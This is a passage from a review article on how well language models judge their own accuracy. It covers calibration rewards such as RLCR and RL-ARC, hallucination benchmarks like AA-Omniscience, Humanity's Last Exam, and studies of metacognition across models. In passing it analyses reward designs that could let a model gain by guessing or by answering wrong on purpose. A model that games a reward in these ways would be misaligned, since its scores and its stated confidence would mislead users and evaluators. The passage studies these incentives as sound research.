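CALIBER's later estimate did respond to the answer. On unfamiliar subjects, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points from the first estimate to the second when its answer was right, and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong. Matching each estimate to its own target also helped on these subjects. When the researchers swapped the targets, ECE worsened on all three unfamiliar sets for both models, although the smaller model did slightly better on the maths problems.

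The one large loss of accuracy was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the 30B model scored 59.9% after correctness-only training and 42.8% with RLCR. It scored 58.0% with CALIBER, and the smaller model lost no accuracy with RLCR. Sharing a reward between answer and confidence does not fully explain the drop, because the other methods also used a shared reward.

### Confidence in the reasoning

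A model can also reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for its confidence in its reasoning, r, as well as its confidence in its answer, q. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract a further penalty:

- if the answer is right, λ₁ × (q − r)²
- if the answer is wrong, λ₂ × r²

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound, so r can only be trained through the correctness of the answer.

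The arithmetic from the start of this section shows what the penalty does. If both weights equal λ and the model knows only that it has a chance p of being right, it earns the most by stating

q = p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

With λ = 1 and p = 0.5, the best confidence to state is 40%. The reward therefore favours slight underconfidence, which may help offset a model's usual overconfidence. At the best confidence, the average reward is p² / (1 + λp(1 − p)), which still increases with p, so a model can't raise its average reward by making deliberate errors.

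On maths tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.9% after correctness-only training, 54.8% with RLCR and 56.5% with RL-ARC. Its expected calibration error was 0.40, 0.22 and 0.18 respectively. RL-ARC improved on RLCR mostly in accuracy and calibration, as AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. With Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.83.

On unfamiliar subjects, both honest-confidence rewards, RLCR and RL-ARC, sometimes preserved accuracy better than correctness-only training did. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these subjects was 51.4% before training, 47.2% after correctness-only training, 51.0% after RLCR and 51.6% after RL-ARC. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost accuracy under all three methods, but most under correctness-only training.

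### How much accuracy RLCR costs

Four of these studies compared RLCR with correctness-only training on the kind of question the models were trained on. Counting each combination of model and subject once, the models trained with RLCR were less accurate in all 14 comparisons, by a median of 0.9 percentage points.

| Study | Comparisons | Loss of accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | 4 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
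| Finlay and colleagues | 2 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Lee and Lee | 4 | 0.6 to 7.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | 4 | 0.9 to 4.5 |

The loss appears so regularly that it is unlikely to be chance, but it is usually small. The largest is from Lee and Lee's Llama model, and the next three are from Ma and colleagues. Tan and colleagues found an exception in HotpotQA with gaps, where Gemma 4 E2B was more accurate with the same reward than with correctness-only training at every level of difficulty. The table leaves out their results because they report accuracy separately by difficulty.

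### Leaving confidence to a separate classifier

A developer who cannot accept any loss of accuracy can train a model for correctness alone and use a separate classifier, which cannot change the answers, to estimate confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to read each question and response and predict whether the answer was right. Lee and Lee also tested an external confidence estimator. The table compares the classifiers' AUROC with that of jointly trained models, which were trained with RLCR in the first two rows and RL-ARC in the others.

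| Model and training questions | Familiar: joint | Familiar: classifier | Unfamiliar: joint | Unfamiliar: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths (RL-ARC) | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths (RL-ARC) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The classifiers matched or beat joint training on familiar questions in three of the four rows, but joint training did better on unfamiliar questions in every row. A developer whose users ask a narrow range of questions might therefore prefer a classifier, although a classifier as large as the original model roughly doubles the cost of running the system.

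Damani and colleagues offer several possible reasons why joint training generalizes better: the model writes out its doubts before stating its confidence, it has to keep adjusting that confidence as its answers improve, and it can use the same internal representations for both tasks. They tested part of the first idea by training new classifiers on RLCR responses with the stated confidence removed. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted correctness better from these responses than from those of the correctness-only model. At 7 billion weights the difference largely disappeared, so a larger classifier could apparently find the same warning signs in the solution itself.

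## Accuracy and self-knowledge compared across released models

Most of the training experiments used open models, whose weights anyone can change. Outside researchers can't retrain the leading commercial models in the same way, but they can test whether the most accurate models are also the best at detecting their own errors.

Park and colleagues tested three commercial models from late 2025 the same way they had tested the open models. They asked each model for an answer and, separately, for a "yes" or "no" on whether it knew the answer. The last two columns are calculated from their published totals.

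| Model | Accuracy | Type-2 d′ | Right answers with "yes" | Wrong answers with "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 0.95 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 0.68 | 97% | 88% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 0.94 | 95% | 77% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were almost equally accurate, but Claude responded "no" on 47% of the questions it got wrong and Gemini on only 12%, though Claude also responded "no" on 16% of the questions it got right. GPT 5.2 made twice as many errors as either model but distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones as well as Claude did.

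How often a model's self-reports match its results is a poor measure of self-knowledge when accuracy is high. By that measure, Gemini would rank first, with 90.7% agreement, and Claude last, with 81.9%. But all three models would have scored higher by always saying "yes", since their agreement would then have equalled their accuracy.

More accurate models tended to have higher type-2 d′, with a rank correlation of about 0.73 across the three commercial models and five of the open models before training. Some correlation is expected because type-2 d′ does not correct for how well a model does the task. Training can also weaken the relationship. After training, the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 reached a type-2 d′ of 1.02, higher than any of the commercial models, with an accuracy of 51%.

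### Right, wrong and declined

Most tests of commercial models report only accuracy. An exception is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics from a company that compares AI models. It treats a wrong answer differently from a refusal and reports three scores:

- accuracy = right / all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)
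- net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A model can easily gain on one score while losing on another. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40.

| Change to the model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 40 |
| It guesses on the 40 and gets 10 right | 60% | 100% | 20 |
| It learns the answers to 30 of the 40 | 80% | 50% | 70 |
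| It declines every question | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Guessing raises accuracy, so scoring by accuracy alone rewards it. In the third row, the model makes the same 10 errors as before, but its hallucination rate more than doubles because it has fewer questions left to decline. A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. In one version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

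In four sets of results since AA-Omniscience launched, the most accurate model has never had the lowest hallucination rate. At launch, Grok 4 was the most accurate and Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. Claude Fable 5.1 was then the most accurate in a version of the test where MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate. Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026 as *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 was again the most accurate, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score.

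For a few models, the published scores are enough to work out how many questions each model got right, got wrong and left unanswered. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro are from the original test and were reported in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
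|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 54% | 41% | 6% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (October 2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Carbon answered only slightly more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, on a somewhat harder set, but it answered just 5% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 41% for Gemini 3 Pro. Carbon also had a higher net score than Claude Fable 5.1, despite answering fewer questions correctly.

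But Carbon might just be more cautious, and no better at telling what it knows. If we treat answering as "yes" and declining as "no", the hallucination rate resembles one of the two rates used to compute type-2 d′, the share of wrong answers that got a "yes". The other is the share of known answers that the model was willing to give. The test cannot measure that, because we don't learn what a model would have said to a question it declined.

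We can still estimate type-2 d′ by assuming what share of its unanswered questions each model would have got right. At 10%, d′ is about 1.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, 1.6 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.7 for Carbon. At 50%, the values are 0.1, 0.6 and 1.6. Carbon has the highest d′ under any assumption that applies equally to all three. It would lose its lead over Fable only if it had declined far more questions that it could have answered than Fable did. So Fable, the more accurate of the two, probably discriminates less well, though asking both to guess on the questions they declined would be a better test.

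These results predate the newest models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above Gemini 4 Neon at the top of a broader index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That ranking is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because in the index's latest version accuracy on Omniscience counts for only 10% of the total and avoiding hallucinations for 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The rest comes from coding, science, office work and other tasks.

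### Calibration on a very hard exam

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks models on 2,500 expert-level questions and asks them to state their confidence in each answer. Its calibration error groups answers by confidence, as ECE does, but squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root:

calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (accuracy in group b − mean confidence in group b)² )

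This score is the square root of the calibration term in Murphy's decomposition. Respondent C would have an error of 36%, while A and B would both have zero, so it does not measure discrimination, and neither does ECE.

More accurate models look much better calibrated on this exam. The 22 models with accuracy below 10% had calibration errors of 69 to 89 percentage points, while the 11 models above 30% for which Scale Labs gives an error had errors of 20 to 57 points. Much of this difference follows from accuracy itself, since a model that always reports 90% confidence has a smaller calibration error on this exam the more often it is right.

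Among those 11 stronger models, the relationship between higher accuracy and lower error nearly disappears, with a rank correlation of about 0.2. Two of them got 46.5% and 46.4% of the questions right but had errors of 20 and 51 points. In a February 2026 table reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 (45.9% against 34.4%) but had a slightly larger error (50 points against 46).

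The exam probably makes models look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use. Its creators accepted questions only if several leading models failed them, or did no better than chance on the multiple-choice ones. Choosing questions that respondents get wrong also selects for their confident mistakes, as with Koriat's misleading questions. Errors in the answer key add to the apparent overconfidence. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested after an investigation that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated the finding.

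Some newer tests combine accuracy and confidence in a single score. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced one for models that make decisions about documents and similar material, scoring each answer from 0 to 100. Right answers score above 50 and wrong ones below 50, with the exact score depending on the model's confidence, so a model can't gain by answering wrong on purpose. Whether it does best by reporting its confidence honestly depends on how the score changes with confidence. If the score changed linearly, a model would do best to claim 100% confidence whenever its answer was more likely right than wrong.

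### Answering or delegating

A model's stated confidence may reflect how people write about confidence more than the model's own state. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, which Ackerman presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, therefore examines the behavior of 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, rather than their stated confidence.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model first sees a record of 50 questions that shows how often a simulated teammate is right. It then gets new questions on science or general knowledge and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate. The goal is to maximize the team's correct answers, so the model should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had identified those questions, at least roughly, by testing the same model earlier.

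A model could do fairly well just by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely delegation followed the model's own results after controlling for other variables. These included the question's topic and length, human difficulty ratings where available and, for some models, the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

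Many models had a positive correlation, but the highest was about 0.3, so that model's own results explained about 9% of the remaining variation in its choices. Few models showed this correlation on all four question sets. Delegation followed the spread of the model's answer probabilities more closely, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. This second measure tests whether a model uses its uncertainty, even if that uncertainty is a poor predictor of whether its answers are correct. The models' uncertainty often predicted correctness poorly, as the AUROC of their top answer probabilities ranged only from 0.5 to 0.75.

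Newer and more capable models generally showed stronger effects on both measures, and the trend in the first was statistically significant on three of the four question sets. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, among the most capable models in the study, did poorly. Ackerman suggests that GPT-5 was too reluctant to delegate, a bias that nearly all the OpenAI models shared. So a model may have useful information about its own accuracy and still act on a habit it acquired in training.

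Part of the trend may also come from the method. Models changed their answers between the earlier test and the game on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer. Weaker models did so more often, so the earlier results were a less accurate record of what they knew during the game. Leaving out the changed answers reduced the newer models' advantage but did not remove it.

The practical benefit was small. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Several models also misread signs of difficulty, and were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at them.

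Another of Ackerman's games tests whether a model can predict what it would say. The experimenter tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, all from OpenAI, avoided their earlier answers on both question sets in a way that no simpler strategy could explain. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. The models that succeeded at this game were not generally the ones that delegated well, so predicting one's answer and judging whether it will be right may be separate abilities.

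### Whose errors confidence predicts

Ackerman's controls remove several signs that a question is hard, but some questions may be hard for language models in general for reasons unrelated to those signs. A model that recognised such questions would delegate well without knowing anything specific about its own abilities. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested for this by comparing 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six sets of questions. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, and separately had it try to answer.

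The first step was factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could account for many correlated responses. On general-knowledge questions, a single factor captured about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence. The models largely agreed on which questions were harder and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered "no". Confidence on mathematics and scientific programming did not fit this pattern, and the analysis's statistical assumptions did not hold there.

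Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If each model's predictions reflect its own strengths, a model that predicts it can answer a question should be more likely to get it right than one that predicts it can't. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 0 when differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in results. Tau averaged 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad-level mathematics. Even these small values can arise when the models' predictions don't depend on the question. A weak model that always answers "no" and a strong one that always answers "yes" will produce a positive tau because the strong one is right more often. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every set except one.

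The exception was a set of mathematics problems, where tau averaged 0.072 and did not depend on differences in accuracy. The effect came almost entirely from pairs where only one model had been trained to reason at length. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and judged by the result. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge, because the model has to do the task to find out whether it can. Solving the problem first may work just as well for a user who only wants to know whether to trust an answer, but it saves no computation.

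They also chose typical models for a closer test and asked each one the confidence question 20 times. The table gives AUROCs for three ways of predicting which of a model's answers were right: the model's own share of "yes" replies, the average reply of all the models, and a simple classifier that used the question and surface features of the reasoning before the reply, such as hedging words.

| Questions | Model | Own replies | All models' replies | Classifier |
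|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Broad academic exam | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

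In six of the seven rows, the average reply of all the models predicted a model's success better than that model's own replies did. Averaging over many models cancels out their individual mistakes, so this result does not prove that the model had no private information. Comparing models in pairs gives better evidence because it tests one model's judgment against another's. The classifier also had an advantage over the models because the researchers fitted it to answers already marked right or wrong.

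Moran and Whiting conclude that a model's confidence predicts another model's errors about as well as the first model's own. Their method would miss weak private knowledge, because a "yes" or "no" doesn't show small differences in confidence. Probes of internal states have found at most a little private knowledge, and only on factual questions, so the two kinds of evidence largely agree.

Ackerman's positive results are compatible with this. Models may be able to predict which questions they are likely to get wrong, based mostly on what makes questions hard for any language model. That is enough to warn a user about a doubtful answer, but it is much less useful for software that sends each question to the most confident model, because the models tend to have low confidence on the same questions.

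### Differences that come bundled together

Released models differ in size, training data and post-training all at once, so a correlation between accuracy and self-knowledge across models does not show how training one affects the other. Suppose a small model has an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.65, and a large one has 70% and 0.80. Before release, the developer trains the large model for correct answers, which raises its accuracy to 80% but lowers its AUROC to 0.75. The large model still scores higher than the small one on both measures, so a comparison of the released models would not reveal that the training lowered AUROC.

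Claude Fable 5.1 is more accurate than Gemini 4 Carbon but also makes many more errors. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's work on accuracy caused the errors. Google may have trained Carbon to decline more often, or the two companies may have set different thresholds for answering.

Comparing successive models from one developer removes some of these differences, but not enough to identify what caused a change. The hallucination rate of Google's models fell from 88% with Gemini 3 Pro to 4% with Gemini 4 Argon in less than a year, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's gain on the overall index to fewer hallucinations. To find the cause of the drop, an outsider would need copies of the same model from before and after each stage of training, tested on the same questions with the same prompts.
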